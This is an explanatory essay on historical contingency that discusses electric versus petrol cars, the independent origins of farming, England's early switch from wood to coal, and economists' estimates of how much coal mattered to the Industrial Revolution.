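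They modelled manufacturers' choice of engine against the conditions of the time, above all access to electricity, and found that patchy supply had confined makers of electric cars to urban areas. Private utilities saw little profit in supplying households, and in the early 1930s most homes still had a poor supply or none. Federal loans for rural electrification came with Roosevelt's New Deal, but the car industry had been committed to petrol since the 1910s, and the spread of the grid did not change that.

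Taalbi and Nielsen then simulated a history in which the grid spread at a similar pace but 15 or 20 years earlier. That was enough to tip the balance towards electric cars, especially in cities. In the most plausible version, electric cars served the cities while petrol cars remained stronger in touring and the countryside. Taalbi and Nielsen estimate that carbon dioxide emissions per mile of personal transport could have been up to 75% lower in 1940. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, a commentary on the study, reports that in the simulation with a 20-year shift, electric cars took 68–79% of the market and carbon dioxide emissions per car were 60% lower.

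Modern evidence suggests that infrastructure also affects adoption. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (2022) used data from 422 Norwegian municipalities between 2010 and 2017 to compare places that received their first charging stations with estimates of what would have happened there without them. The results are consistent with chargers raising sales of electric cars, partly by easing drivers' fear of running out of charge.

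The simulation is weaker evidence for contingency because it moves the grid 20 years earlier and leaves the rest of history unchanged. Taken literally, that puts the first public power stations in the early 1860s, before engineers had a practical dynamo. An earlier political commitment to supplying homes is easier to imagine, but it would have been a major policy change rather than a small accident. The study does show that the type of car that won depended on whether cars or household electricity spread first.

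Once petrol had won, it benefited from what the business scholar Gregory Unruh in 2000 called carbon lock-in, in which fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions that serve them reinforce each other. A rival to the petrol car therefore also has to compete with filling stations, repair skills, engineering standards, and the firms and public agencies that depend on them.

### How long does a lead last?

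In Arthur's basic model, lock-in is permanent because a technology's value keeps rising with every adoption. If A leads by 50 adoptions in the example above, B's value must rise by more than 48 before even the people who lean towards it will buy it. Arthur recognised that real gains from experience can run out, and that two technologies may then share the market. If the value of a lead is capped, a large enough fall in the rival's cost can overcome it.

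Battery prices have tested petrol's lead over electric cars. According to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026*, more than 20 million electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, were sold in 2025, a quarter of all new cars. Sales of petrol and diesel cars never return to their 2017 peak in any of the agency's scenarios. If the industry committed itself to petrol in the 1910s, as Taalbi and Nielsen think, the lead lasted about a century.

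Along with costs, government subsidies for electric cars and limits on emissions contributed to the change, and sales often fell when governments withdrew support. The United States ended its tax credits after September 2025, and sales in the last quarter were 45% lower than a year earlier, though some buyers had bought early to get the credits. In New Zealand, sales dropped by 70% after the government removed a discount.

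China is the best evidence that electric cars can now win on price. Nearly 70% of the battery cars sold there in 2025 were cheaper than their conventional equivalents before any government incentive, up from around 50% in 2021. The government reduced its support in 2026, and total electric sales fell in the first quarter. But in April, according to preliminary figures, electric cars made up a record share of new car sales, above 60%. In Germany the average battery car still cost about 20% more than a conventional one in 2025, and in the United States fewer than a fifth of the electric models on sale had a starting price below that of a typical petrol car, roughly $40,000.

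Fuel prices have also favoured electric cars since the conflict in the Middle East raised the price of oil. IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026) reports strong growth in Australia, Europe and Korea in the second quarter, and weaker demand in China and the United States. So the same change in technology is ending petrol's lead at very different times in different countries.

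The cars already on the road will take longer to change. Electric cars made up 97% of new sales in Norway in 2025 but only a little over a third of all cars there. Worldwide, they were about 5% of all cars. Taalbi and Nielsen estimate that a new petrol car takes 20 years to replace, so many of those sold in 2026 will still be running in the mid-2040s.

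## Was farming bound to begin?

The history of cars and reactors shows that accidents can affect the form a change takes. Farming is a better test of whether a change has to happen at all, and it is the determinists' best case, because people started it many times in places that had no contact with one another. Humans lived mainly by hunting and gathering for more than 95% of the last 200,000 years. Then, within about 8,000 years, people in at least eleven separate regions began to domesticate plants or animals (Larson, Piperno and colleagues, 2014, *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*).

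### How many times did farming begin?

Larson and colleagues place these origins in two periods, from 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and from 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. The often-repeated claim that farming began everywhere at once is therefore too simple. For example, Levine writes in *Can we solve the industrial revolution?* that seven groups invented it within 2,000 years of each other.

The number of independent origins of farming depends on what qualifies as independent. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger counted about ten in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001). Fuller, Denham and Allaby write in *Plant domestication and agricultural ecologies* (2023) that people domesticated plants in "dozens of world regions", but some of those people may have got the idea of farming from their neighbours.

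The evidence that farming began independently is strong in the best-studied regions. In eastern North America, people began to grow sunflower, goosefoot, marsh elder and a local squash about 6,000 years ago, and maize from Mexico reached them only about 4,000 years later. The evidence is thinner in New Guinea, where it consists largely of ditches that people may have dug to control water for taro.

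So many origins in so short a time are unlikely to be a coincidence. Richerson and colleagues reckon that people with fully modern abilities spent about 30,000 years in the ice age without making real progress towards farming. Suppose that such people were equally likely to start at any time in the last 42,000 years. The chance that all eleven origins would fall in the last 12,000 is then (12 ÷ 42)¹¹, or about one in a million. Something must have changed across much of the world, and researchers have proposed several causes:

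| Proposed cause | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Slow growth of population | Crowding and hunger build up over many millennia before farming |
| Sudden cold or drought | Farming begins during a downturn |
| A stable climate | No farming in the ice age, and many origins after it |
| Stronger seasons | The earliest farming where summer and winter, or wet and dry months, differ most, with settled life and food stores coming first |

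### A climate steady enough to farm

Richerson and colleagues argue that farming was impossible in the last ice age and, in the long run, compulsory after it. Temperature and dust records in Greenland ice cores show that the ice-age climate often changed sharply within a decade or two. Off California, water temperatures fluctuated by about 8°C in the ice age but by only about 2°C in the Holocene, the warm period that began 11,600 years ago. The ice-age air was also drier and contained less carbon dioxide, which plants need to grow.

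Weather still destroys roughly 10% of a typical country's crops. Richerson and colleagues suggest that floods and droughts that now come once a century may have come once a decade in the ice age, so that farmers would have suffered crippling losses in most years. Foragers could cope by switching between many wild species, but specializing in a few would have been too risky.

The strongest part of the climate argument is about how long the right conditions lasted. Even in the Near East, where the change was fast, people took about 4,000 years to go from hunting and gathering to farming villages. A warm spell near the end of the ice age, from 14,500 to 12,900 years ago, lasted less than half that long. During that spell, the Natufians of the eastern Mediterranean settled in villages and harvested wild wheat and barley. When the cold came back, they returned to a more mobile life. Their successors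 domesticated the same plants after the climate had warmed and become stable.

Some archaeologists think instead that the cold drove the Natufians to try cultivation. Radiocarbon dates for the crucial centuries are too imprecise to settle the order of events. But the last ice age had about fifteen similar climate swings, and none led to farming anywhere.

Richerson and colleagues use some simple mathematics to reject the slow growth of population as a cause. Let z be the population as a share of what the land can support, z₀ its starting value, and r the fastest yearly rate of growth. The time needed to reach z is

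(1 ÷ r) × ln[z(1 − z₀) ÷ (z₀(1 − z))]

A foraging population that starts at 1% of what its land can support, and can grow by up to 1% a year, reaches 99% of that limit in about 920 years. Foragers would have faced crowding many times during the ice age, so crowding alone cannot explain why they began to farm when they did.

An earlier warm period began about 130,000 years ago, and nobody seems to have farmed then. Richerson and colleagues reply that people did not yet behave like modern humans, and that the climate may have been less steady than it is now. Either may be right, but together these replies leave only one long, stable period in which modern people could have farmed. The eleven regions are good evidence that different societies respond to the same opportunity in similar ways, but much weaker evidence about which feature of the new climate created that opportunity, because they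 all went through the same warming.

### Seasons and storage

In *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, the economist Andrea Matranga (2024) points to a different feature, the stronger seasons caused by changes in the Earth's tilt and orbit as the ice age ended. By 12,000 years ago, the yearly swing in sunlight in the northern hemisphere was larger than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. Summers there produced plenty of food and winters very little, while nearer the equator food was scarce in the dry season. People could survive these lean months by storing food, but then they had to live beside their stores.

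Matranga models a band that can spend July on a hill and December in a valley. The hill yields 1 + σ units of food in July and 1 − σ in December, where σ measures how seasonal the climate is. The valley yields nothing in July and 1 − σ + γ in December, so γ is the benefit of being able to move. If the band settles on the hill and stores its surplus, it eats 1 unit in each month. The band values food in a way that makes hunger in one month count for more than plenty in the other (its utility is the sum of the logarithms), so it settles when

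(1 + σ)(1 − σ + γ) < 1

If γ = 0.2 and seasons are mild (σ = 0.3), the left side is 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17, and the band keeps moving. If seasons are strong (σ = 0.7), it is 1.7 × 0.5 = 0.85, and the band settles. Its members eat 2 units a year instead of 2.2, but they no longer starve in winter. In Matranga's account, settled people who already store wild seeds are quite likely to learn to plant them.

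To test this, Matranga combined a simulation of the world's climate over the last 22,000 years with estimates of when each region took up farming. An extra 8°C difference between summer and winter was associated with farming starting about 1,500 years earlier in his preferred estimate, though his introduction gives 1,000. He also estimated the chance that people in a map square a few hundred kilometres across would invent farming in a given 500-year period. The chance was about 1 in 2,600 where seasonal differences were average and 1 in 77 where they were largest.

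The second estimate rests on only seven inventions of farming. When Matranga left out the places that never took up farming, the link between seasons and invention was no longer statistically significant, although a similar link between seasons and the date of settlement remained. The archaeological evidence is also mixed. He checked four predictions in each of the seven regions, such as that people settled and stored food before they farmed, and confirmed 22 of the 28. In Mexico people grew some crops before they settled, and in eastern North America they cultivated plants while they were still mobile.

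Matranga's theory accounts for why nobody invented farming in New Zealand, Argentina or the temperate parts of Australia and South Africa, which a stable climate alone cannot explain. Their climates are much like those where farming began, but the seasons strengthened only in the northern hemisphere. New Guinea, which lies close to the equator and is not among his seven regions, is harder for the theory to explain.

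Levine thinks Matranga has answered the question and no further research is needed, but few archaeologists would agree. *Let's go fishing* (2021), a study of how small-scale societies get their food, reports that researchers have no consensus on which explanation to use. The two climate theories are also compatible, since people who store food for the winter still need a climate in which next year's harvest is likely to succeed.

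### Farming as one choice among many

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue in their essay *How to change the course of human history* that farming "did not mark an irreversible threshold in social evolution". A chapter of their book *The Dawn of Everything* is about how Neolithic peoples "avoided agriculture".

Their case has three main parts. First, people took up farming slowly, over about 3,000 years in northern China, 3,000 to 4,000 in the Middle East and 5,000 in Mexico. Second, most of them farmed only part of the time, alongside hunting, gathering and fishing, and some gave it up. Third, foragers already lived in many kinds of society. At Göbekli Tepe, in what is now Turkey, they put up large carved stone pillars from about 9000 BCE, apparently without chiefs or a state.

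Researchers once thought that people could domesticate a cereal within 100 to 200 years, but it is now widely accepted that the process was much slower. Larson and colleagues report that wheat, barley and rice took 2,000 to 4,000 years to evolve heads that hold their seeds until the harvest, a key sign of domestication. Fuller and colleagues regard the changes in the plants as unintended results of the way people lived. Harvesting with sickles, for example, favours plants that keep their seeds, whether or not the harvesters intend it. If nobody was aiming at domestication, its slowness is not evidence that people were choosing to hold back.

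Societies that could have farmed and did not are better evidence for choice. The Jomon people of Japan lived in settled villages and made large amounts of pottery 11,000 years ago, but they grew no clearly domesticated plants until about 3,000 years ago. Full-scale farming arrived with rice from the mainland some 500 years later. Foragers in California lived largely on acorns until Europeans came. Both groups had plentiful wild food, so they may have had less reason to farm.

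### Did farmers win whatever people chose?

Determinists reply that farming would spread even if most societies preferred foraging. Farmed land feeds more people, so farmers come to outnumber their neighbours and can absorb them, buy them out or drive them out. Richerson and colleagues call this a "competitive ratchet". The physicist Tom Murphy, who also argues that farming led inevitably to ecological breakdown, makes the same point against Graeber and Wengrow in Do the Math's *Was Modernity Inevitable?*. He argues that people may try many arrangements, but some will not survive contact with others.

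Farmers can overtake foragers with a small advantage in population growth. If their numbers grow 0.1 percentage points a year faster than foragers', they go from 1% of a region's people to half in about 4,600 years, or in about 920 years if the gap is 0.5 points. The historian Walter Scheidel, in *Resetting History's Dial?* (2022), accepts most of what Graeber and Wengrow say about farming's slow start but points out that it had spread almost everywhere by 2,500 years ago. He writes that farming was still a trap, even though it closed slowly. Population growth helped to close it, because a crowded region could no longer feed itself by foraging.

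If this is right, farming could spread without making anyone's life better, and the skeletons of early farmers support that. Early farmers were shorter than their foraging ancestors and had more joint disease. In the central Ohio Valley, foragers averaged 165 cm in height and farmers about 3 cm less. But the foragers' bones averaged eleven Harris lines, which form when a child starts to grow again after a period of starvation, and the farmers' bones averaged four. The lines became markedly rarer with farming in five of the seven places where researchers have compared them. Early farmers seem to have eaten worse on average but gone hungry less often. People might well have chosen that trade-off, as Matranga argues, so we cannot tell from the bones whether farming spread by choice or by competition.

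Long-run population growth fits the reply. Murphy puts the average after farming began at 0.042% a year, which doubles a population in about 1,700 years and is at least ten times the earlier rate. Growth was far less steady over shorter periods. In *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe*, Stephen Shennan and colleagues (2013) used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period to roughly estimate its population. They found that in much of central and north-western Europe, the population rose quickly after farming arrived and later fell sharply. They found no link between these falls and the climate.

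Radiocarbon dates are an imperfect measure of population because they also depend on where archaeologists have dug. But if the pattern is real, a farming community had no guarantee of lasting success. The ratchet requires only that farmers as a group keep their lead over foragers, as they did across Europe. Elsewhere, as in the Great Basin of the western United States, foragers sometimes gained ground for a time.

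### Which parts were predictable?

Once the climate had settled, farming was very likely to begin somewhere. Matranga counts seven inventions of farming. If that were the average over many reruns of the last 12,000 years with the same climate, the chance of no inventions would be e⁻⁷ by the Poisson formula, or about one in 1,100. Seven is a small sample, but even if the true average were three, the chance would be only 5%. The steady climate did not have to arrive when it did, and no human choice caused it. Vinsel asks of any contingent event what it was contingent upon, and for farming the main answer is the climate.

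Where farming would begin was much less certain. If Matranga's estimate of a 1 in 77 chance every 500 years is right, even a square with the strongest seasons had only about a 27% chance of inventing farming in 12,000 years. The location also depended on which plants were available, and estimates of where they grew are still changing. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen reported in *New study maps where wheat, barley and rye grew* (2026) that the wild ancestors of these crops were probably much less widespread in the Middle East 12,000 years ago than archaeologists had thought.

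Farming first appeared soon after the climate became stable, but other regions started over the next 7,000 years or so, and some never did. Someone who fully understood how farming begins could have forecast it 11,600 years ago within a few thousand years, but not the millennium in which a given people would start.

The form farming took varied most. People in different regions domesticated different plants, some before settling down and others after. In the Near East they settled first, while in Mexico they grew squash some 4,000 years before maize and beans started to become staples. The plants influenced the kind of society that followed. Scheidel notes that the earliest large states all arose where people had domesticated crops early, but only where those crops were productive and easy to store. Farming did not lead to large states in New Guinea, where people grew bananas, yams and taro,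 which were hard to store and hard for a ruler to seize.

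## Why did England switch from wood to coal?

People in at least eleven regions took up farming independently, but England led the switch from wood to coal almost alone. Later countries could copy its methods or buy its coal. Historians therefore can't count independent cases, as they can for farming. They have to ask whether the causes of England's switch were ordinary ones that would eventually have appeared elsewhere.

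England took three centuries to switch from wood to coal. Coal provided 10% of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, 35% in 1660, 64% in 1760 and 93% in 1860, according to the economic historian Robert Allen (2013), in *Energy Transitions in History*. The energy total includes human and animal muscle power as well as fuel.

### Heat before steam

Steam engines had little to do with the first half of England's switch from wood to coal. When Thomas Newcomen developed his engine in 1712 to pump water out of coal mines, the mines were already producing about 3 million tons a year, by Nef's estimate. Nef found in customs records called port books that the coal shipped around England rose twentyfold between 1563 and 1685. Turnbull reports that Nef thought seventeenth-century industry burned about a million tons a year and that households may have used twice as much for heating and cooking.

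Coal use grew by about 1.7% a year between 1560 and 1800, according to Wrigley's figures in Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*. At that rate, it doubles every 41 years and grows 57-fold over the period, without any sudden break.

Historians disagree about when coal overtook wood, mainly because nobody recorded how much wood people burned. Brolin (2025), in *Studies in Earth-system economic history*, calculates from one set of estimates that coal supplied more energy than any other single source by 1620 and more than all the others combined by 1710. His own higher estimates of wood yields move those dates to the 1670s and 1740s. Even the later dates come before Watt's engine. Western Europe did not reach the same point until about 1850, and by then industry was the main user.

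### Land for food or land for fuel

Wrigley's idea of the organic economy explains why the switch mattered so much. Grain for people, fodder for working animals and wood for fires all depend on the sunlight that plants capture each year, so they compete for the same land. Coal is the remains of plants that grew millions of years ago, and a mine takes up hardly any land.

Rough figures show how much land firewood required. Ishida (2026), in *Conditions for coal dependence in preindustrial societies*, takes a person's food as about 11 megajoules of energy a day and their fuel as about 55, or 3.1 kg of firewood. Historical estimates for northern Europe range from 2.7 to 4.3 kg a day. Forest yields roughly five times as much energy per hectare as a grain field, so one person's fuel needs about as much land as their food. A society that lived entirely on grain and firewood would have to keep about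 half its productive land as forest. If coal replaced the firewood, the same land could feed about twice as many people.

Real landscapes were more complicated, since people also kept animals and cut a lot of firewood from hedges, but coal still saved an enormous amount of land. By 1800 the English were using about ten times as much coal as wood, and about a tenth of the country was woodland. To replace the coal, they would have had to cover all of England with carefully managed trees.

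This explains what coal made possible, but not why people started buying it. A London household in 1600 bought coal to keep warm, not to save farmland.

### Was England running out of wood?

The oldest explanation is that the wood ran out. Nef argued that rising demand for fuel had produced a timber crisis by the sixteenth century. Before then, craftsmen had disliked coal's smoke and fumes, which Nef (1977) thought had given mine owners little reason to dig deep. Many sixteenth-century writers complained about ruined woods and shortages, which seems to support him.

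Historians at the Cambridge Group for the History of Population and Social Structure reject this explanation. Paul Warde, in *The rise of coal*, points out that people all over Europe made the same complaints, although most of Europe did not switch to coal. The ruined woods were usually badly managed rather than overused, and owners looked after the most heavily used woods best because they were valuable. Woodland covered only about 15% of England and Wales at the Domesday survey in 1086, and later clearance removed it from at most a few per cent of the land area.

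In the early 2000s, the Cambridge researchers estimated how much firewood the country could have produced each year without running down its stock. They based this on the area and yield of woodland, the length of hedges, and the trees whose branches people cut regularly. This sustainable supply rose by about 0.1% a year until the mid-eighteenth century. Coal output grew by more than 1% a year, and perhaps 3% under James I (1603–25).

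So the national wood supply did not shrink. But at 0.1% a year, it would grow by only 22% in two centuries, while London's population grew tenfold between 1500 and 1700. Warde agrees that wood prices in London rose faster than coal prices in the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries. He attributes this partly to expensive food, which meant landowners could earn more by clearing a wood and renting out the land for farming. Any wood that survived had to earn a similar rent. Population growth could therefore make wood more expensive by raising food prices, even if it didn't deplete the woods.

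Coal had practical advantages too. Woodcutters worked only in certain seasons and the wood took months to dry, while miners could work for most of the year. A wagonload of firewood contained a lot of air and water, so it gave less heat than a wagonload of coal.

### London and the coal-burning house

Allen agrees that relative prices drove the switch, but he thinks London's growth was also necessary. The city grew from about 50,000 people in 1500 to 200,000 in 1600 and 500,000 in 1700. Suppliers had to bring wood from further away, and wood was expensive to move. Through the Middle Ages, wood and coal had cost about the same per unit of heat, and Londoners used coal for little except burning lime and working iron. They began to try coal for other purposes once wood cost about twice as much per unit of heat.

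Households could not simply burn coal on their existing hearths. The typical medieval house had an open hearth in the middle of a tall room, and the smoke left through a hole in the roof. Coal burns well only in a small enclosed space, so on an open hearth it would probably have gone out. If it had stayed alight, its sulphurous smoke would have made the house unbearable. Builders had to develop a metal or brick grate that let air through the coal, a small fireplace, and a tall, narrow chimney that tapered towards the top to create a strong draught.

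Nobody could patent the taper of a chimney, so no inventor could expect to earn back the cost of experiments. Allen argues that builders instead tried out changes in houses they were already putting up for sale and copied one another's successes, a process he calls collective invention. It works only where people are building many houses close together, so he thinks small towns on the coalfields could not have done it, however cheap their coal.

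Warde's evidence suggests that London was not the only driver. The north-eastern mines, which shipped coal to London, produced about half the coal mined in England and Wales throughout 1560–1700, so output from the other coalfields combined must have grown about as fast. Warde also says that people could burn coal without a chimney, though a chimney helped. London's size probably made the switch earlier and faster in the south-east, but it doesn't explain the growth in other coalfields.

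### A colder climate

Population growth also does not fully explain the timing of the switch. England had roughly as many people in 1300 as in 1600, yet it did not turn to coal in 1300. A lack of technology does not fully explain the delay either, because England had both chimneys and coal by the early fifteenth century.

Brolin therefore tested whether the climate contributed. During the Little Ice Age, a cool period of several centuries, temperatures in England fell quickly after about 1500. Cold weather slows the growth of trees and increases people's need for heat. He wrote equations for the possible supply of firewood (the area of woodland multiplied by its yield) and the demand for fuel (the population multiplied by the need per person), then used reconstructed temperatures from 1200 to 1800 to adjust the yield and the need. He compared 1300 with 1600, when the population was roughly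 the same, to see the effect of the climate.

The calculation does show an effect from the cold. It also implies that England was short of fuel even after counting all the coal, so people must have worn more clothes indoors. The equation therefore measures how much fuel people would have wanted, not how much they bought. Brolin could not check his London figures directly because no records of the city's wood imports survive. The cooling also affected other countries, so it may help explain when people switched but not why the English switched first.

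### New owners for old mines

Henry VIII closed the English monasteries in the 1530s and took their land. The Crown sold most of it by the mid-1550s, including land with coal beneath it. Some historians have argued that the new owners were more eager than the monasteries had been to profit from the coal, and Nef himself thought that changes in mine ownership mattered as well as the price of wood. Warde rejects the Dissolution of the Monasteries as the trigger, because coal use was too widespread and grew too gradually for a single event to have started it.

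The Dissolution can still help researchers measure coal's effects, even if it did not start the switch. In *Energy Transitions in the Long Run*, Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz (2026) built a Malthusian model in which population growth itself eventually causes a change of fuel, which then changes how the population grows. They estimated an equation from the model using the populations of English counties from 1086 to 1750.

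Crowded or fast-growing counties may have been more likely to adopt coal, so simply comparing counties that adopted it with counties that did not could mistake a cause of the switch for one of its effects. To avoid this problem, Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz used the Dissolution, which changed how easily landowners could profit from coal in some places and not in others, for reasons they took to be unrelated to population.

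By 1750, the switch to coal had made population density in the affected counties about 28% higher than it would otherwise have been. If the whole difference built up between 1540 and 1750, coal added only about 0.12 percentage points a year to population growth, too little for anyone at the time to notice.

The method works only if it can separate the effect of coal from the Dissolution's other effects. Parishes that had contained monastic land later had higher farm yields and more people working outside agriculture, and both could have raised the population without any coal. The result also concerns the consequences of the switch rather than its causes. Even if the Dissolution moved some counties towards coal, England might still have switched from wood if the monasteries had survived.

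The increase is too large to have come only from turning woods into fields. If a county was 15% woods and 85% farms, clearing every tree would have added at most 18% to its farmland. The rest probably came because farmers used coal to make lime, which improved acidic soils, and because industries that needed cheap heat grew near the mines.

Other evidence suggests that people and work gathered around coal. By the second half of the seventeenth century, places with good transport to a coalfield already burned mainly coal, while places without it still burned wood. Warde argues that coal kept gaining ground after that because the regions that already used it grew faster than the rest. Textile workers sat still for long hours and needed warm homes, and the woollen industry was gathering on the coalfield in the West Riding of Yorkshire before it needed steam power. According to *Adam Smith revisited*,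 a study of the industry, about 40% of England's male woollen workers lived in the West Riding by the mid-eighteenth century, and 75% by 1817.

### A simulated switch

Ishida uses a simulation to find the conditions under which coal would replace wood in any preindustrial society. The map is a 21-by-21 grid with one coalfield in the centre and forest or farmland everywhere else. Each resident farms one square, which feeds exactly one person. Each resident also needs one unit of fuel per step, which is the amount of wood that one forest square provides.

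Food gives each resident 1 unit of energy. Staying alive takes 0.75 and growing the food takes 0.02, which leaves 0.23 for fetching fuel and having children. Cutting a unit of wood or digging a unit of coal takes 0.01. Carrying it one square takes 0.01 for wood and 0.005 for coal, because coal holds about twice as much heat for its weight.

Suppose a resident lives eight squares from the mine. Coal costs 0.01 + 8 × 0.005 = 0.05. Wood from the next square costs 0.02, so the resident normally burns wood. But if the nearest spare wood is five squares away, it costs 0.06, and coal is cheaper.

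Residents who run short of fuel are more likely to die, and those with energy to spare are more likely to have children. Children usually inherit their parent's preference for wood or coal. They clear forest nearby to settle if they can, and otherwise try to take over a neighbour's farm.

Ishida runs the simulation without coal until the population and the forest settle, and then allows mining. People near the mine switch first. They no longer need the forest that used to supply them, so their children clear it for farms. The population rises and the forest shrinks, so neighbours have to go further for wood, and some of them switch to coal too. Coal use spreads outwards from the mine without anyone in the model inventing anything.

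The process depends on how much of the forest can become farmland. Some forest can't, because the ground is too steep, wet or poor, or because local rules protect it. Ishida changed this proportion and recorded the share of fuel that coal eventually provided:

| Forest that can become farmland | Coal's long-run share in the simulation | Share by simple arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | nearly 100% | 100% |
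| 80% | just under 80% | 75% |
| 60% | about 30% | 33% |
| 40% | nearly 0% | 0% |

The last column assumes that residents eventually clear all the forest they can, and that they burn all the remaining wood before turning to coal. At 60%, 264 of the 440 squares outside the coalfield become farms with one resident each, and 176 stay forest. The forest supplies 176 residents, so the other 88, a third of the total, have to burn coal. At 40% there are 176 residents and 264 squares of forest, so nobody needs coal. More generally, if c is the proportion of forest that can become farmland and f is the number of units of fuel each person needs, coal's share is

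1 − (1 − c) ÷ (c × f)

or zero if this is negative. When f = 1, coal's share starts to rise from zero at c = 50% and climbs steeply. This explains why a fairly small difference in the land produces a large difference in fuel. If each person needs two units, the threshold drops to 33%. Ishida likewise found that doubling the need for fuel made no real difference when only 20% of the forest could become farmland, but a large one at 60%.

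Needing too much fuel can also prevent a switch to coal. If each person needs three units and coal is ten times harder to dig, digging alone takes 0.30, more than the 0.23 a resident has available, and coal use falls to almost nothing. People switch most readily when they need enough fuel to put pressure on the forest but not so much that fetching coal takes more than they have.

The simulation partly supports both Nef and Warde. Its residents never destroy a forest by cutting firewood, because the wood grows back after every step. Wood becomes scarce only because farmers clear the land, as Warde says happened in England. But scarcity still drives the switch to coal, as Nef thought, and coal makes the scarcity worse.

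The model leaves out prices, wages, landlords, rivers and invention, and Ishida did not fit it to any real country, so it can't be used to estimate how likely the English switch was. It does show that a crowded society with coal would not necessarily come to depend on it. England probably met the model's condition about land, since farmers had cleared most of the country by 1086, but nobody has measured how much of the remaining forest could have become farmland.

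### Kaifeng and Holland

Having coal was not enough to make people switch from wood. People in what is now France burned coal in the Palaeolithic, and people in China were mining it systematically about 3,600 years ago. The Romans moved it around Britain by road, river and sea. Coalfields are common across the northern hemisphere, but in nearly all of these places coal only supplemented wood.

The main exception before England was China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), where coal seems to have become a major fuel for ordinary people in the capital, Kaifeng. Ishida suggests that Song China and Britain both had the right combination of fuel needs, land, mining costs and transport. This is plausible but was proposed after the event, and testing it would require measuring the same conditions in regions that had coal but kept burning wood. The Chinese evidence is also about one city,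 whereas coal eventually supplied most of the energy used in England.

Holland had little forest and turned to peat, partly decayed plants from bogs, which people could dig up instead of growing fuel on farmland. The Dutch switch overlapped with the English one, and both countries had busy trade and high wages. They differed in the price of heat, which Allen says was much lower on the British coalfields than anywhere else. The Dutch economy later stopped growing despite having plenty of energy, as Nesta's *What the history of energy tells us about the age of renewables* recounts, so a new fuel did not guarantee lasting growth.

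Warde thinks England's switch needs no special explanation. A commercial economy happened to have coal near the surface, within reach of ports and rivers, when its population was growing. These conditions were each common but rarely occurred together. Holland's example suggests that a crowded trading society with too little wood was likely to look for fuel in the ground, where geology determined whether it found peat or coal.

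## Would industry have taken off without British coal?

By 1760 England got most of its energy from coal. Wrigley thought coal was necessary for the Industrial Revolution but not sufficient. Mokyr thinks that without coal, inventors would have worked on finding substitutes. Two pairs of economists have tried to measure how much coal mattered, and their answers seem to conflict.

### What mining leases imply

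*Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* (Clark and Jacks, 2007) argues that coal mattered little. It starts from the fact that annual coal output grew twelvefold between the 1740s and the 1860s, while the real price at Newcastle rose only moderately. This could mean that coal was always plentiful at about the same cost, and miners dug more as demand grew. It could also mean that the cheap seams were running out and only a stream of inventions kept deeper mining affordable, in which case industrial growth depended on those inventions arriving in time.

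To decide between the two, Clark and Jacks looked at the rent that mine operators paid landowners for each ton, a test they set out in an earlier draft, *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*. An owner can always leave coal in the ground and sell it later. Suppose a ton costs 4.5 shillings to mine and sells for 5.5, which leaves a rent of 1 shilling. If the owner expects a price of 5.6 shillings next year, the rent will be 1.1 shillings, a gain of 10%. Money lent at interest earned about 4.5%, so the owner does better by waiting. In general it pays to wait if

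p₂ − c > (1 + r)(p₁ − c)

where p₁ is today's price, p₂ the price expected next year, c the cost of mining a ton and r the interest rate. If owners had expected costs to climb steeply, those with shallow seams would have held back, and the price would have risen until rents were high enough to make mining worthwhile.

In Clark and Jacks's simulation of a coalfield with steeply rising costs, rents were about 42% of the pithead price, but they averaged about 10% in more than 200 real leases from the north-east. A cartel of mine owners called the Grand Allies also paid £300 a year to keep one colliery near the Tyne closed from 1734 to 1776, which would have been unnecessary if the colliery's owner had expected its coal to become much more valuable.

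This is good evidence about what owners expected, but the simulation assumes that they expected mining technology to stay the same. Owners who were counting on better pumps would also have accepted low rents. The leases also begin about twenty years after Newcomen built his engine. Before the engine, flooding had limited mines to a depth of about 50 metres, according to an Economics Observatory overview of the debate. So the leases suggest that coal output could be expanded cheaply once miners had steam pumps, but they are weaker support for Clark and Jacks's claim that the expansion could have happened at any time before 1760.

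### A Britain that burned Baltic wood

Clark and Jacks also imagined a Europe with no coal, in which Britain had to get the same amount of energy from imported Baltic timber. *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014) reports that they put the cost at no more than 4% of Britain's GDP as late as the 1860s. An economy growing by 0.5% a year makes up a loss of 4% in about eight years. Clark and Jacks accepted that Baltic forests would have been under strain by the 1860s, but the textile revolution would already have been well under way in the 1820s and 1830s. Productivity grew fastest in cotton, by 3.1% a year in their draft, against 0.1% in coal mining.

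The Soft Machines blog argues that the productivity of mining is irrelevant, because coal mattered for its effect on other industries. Brewers, potters, brickmakers, glassmakers and metalworkers all needed cheap heat. The blog accepts that Britain in the 1860s might have been able to afford Baltic firewood, but only because coal had already made the country rich.

An industry can also depend heavily on coal even when coal is a small share of its costs. Between 1875 and 1884 the British cotton industry burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton. The economic historian Theo Balderston argues that coal was a minor expense for the mills only because it was so abundant.

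Iron would have been the hardest product for Britain to supply without coal. Economics Observatory cites an estimate that charcoal from woodland covering half of Britain could have made at most 1.25 million tonnes of iron a year. British output was 180,000 tonnes in 1800 and 2.5 million in 1850. If it grew at a constant rate, it passed that limit in the late 1830s. Britain could have imported iron instead, as it had before, and Clark and Jacks think this would have cost the economy little. But railways, steamships and machines all needed iron, and nobody has calculated what they would have cost if every country had been short of fuel for making it.

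### Cities near coalfields

Fernihough and O'Rourke used a different kind of evidence, the sizes of European cities between 1300 and 1900. Their published article (2021) covers 2,180 cities. They asked whether cities near coalfields grew faster than others once people had coke-fired ironworks and steam engines. Their basic equation is

ln P = a + b + γ × ln C × D

P is a city's population in a given year. The term a captures everything permanent about the city, and b captures whatever affected all cities in that year. C measures how close the city is to a coalfield, and D is 0 before the new technology arrived and 1 afterwards. The main quantity to estimate is γ, the extra growth that came with being near coal. The analysis also accounts for influences such as access to the Atlantic, soil suitable for potatoes, and national borders.

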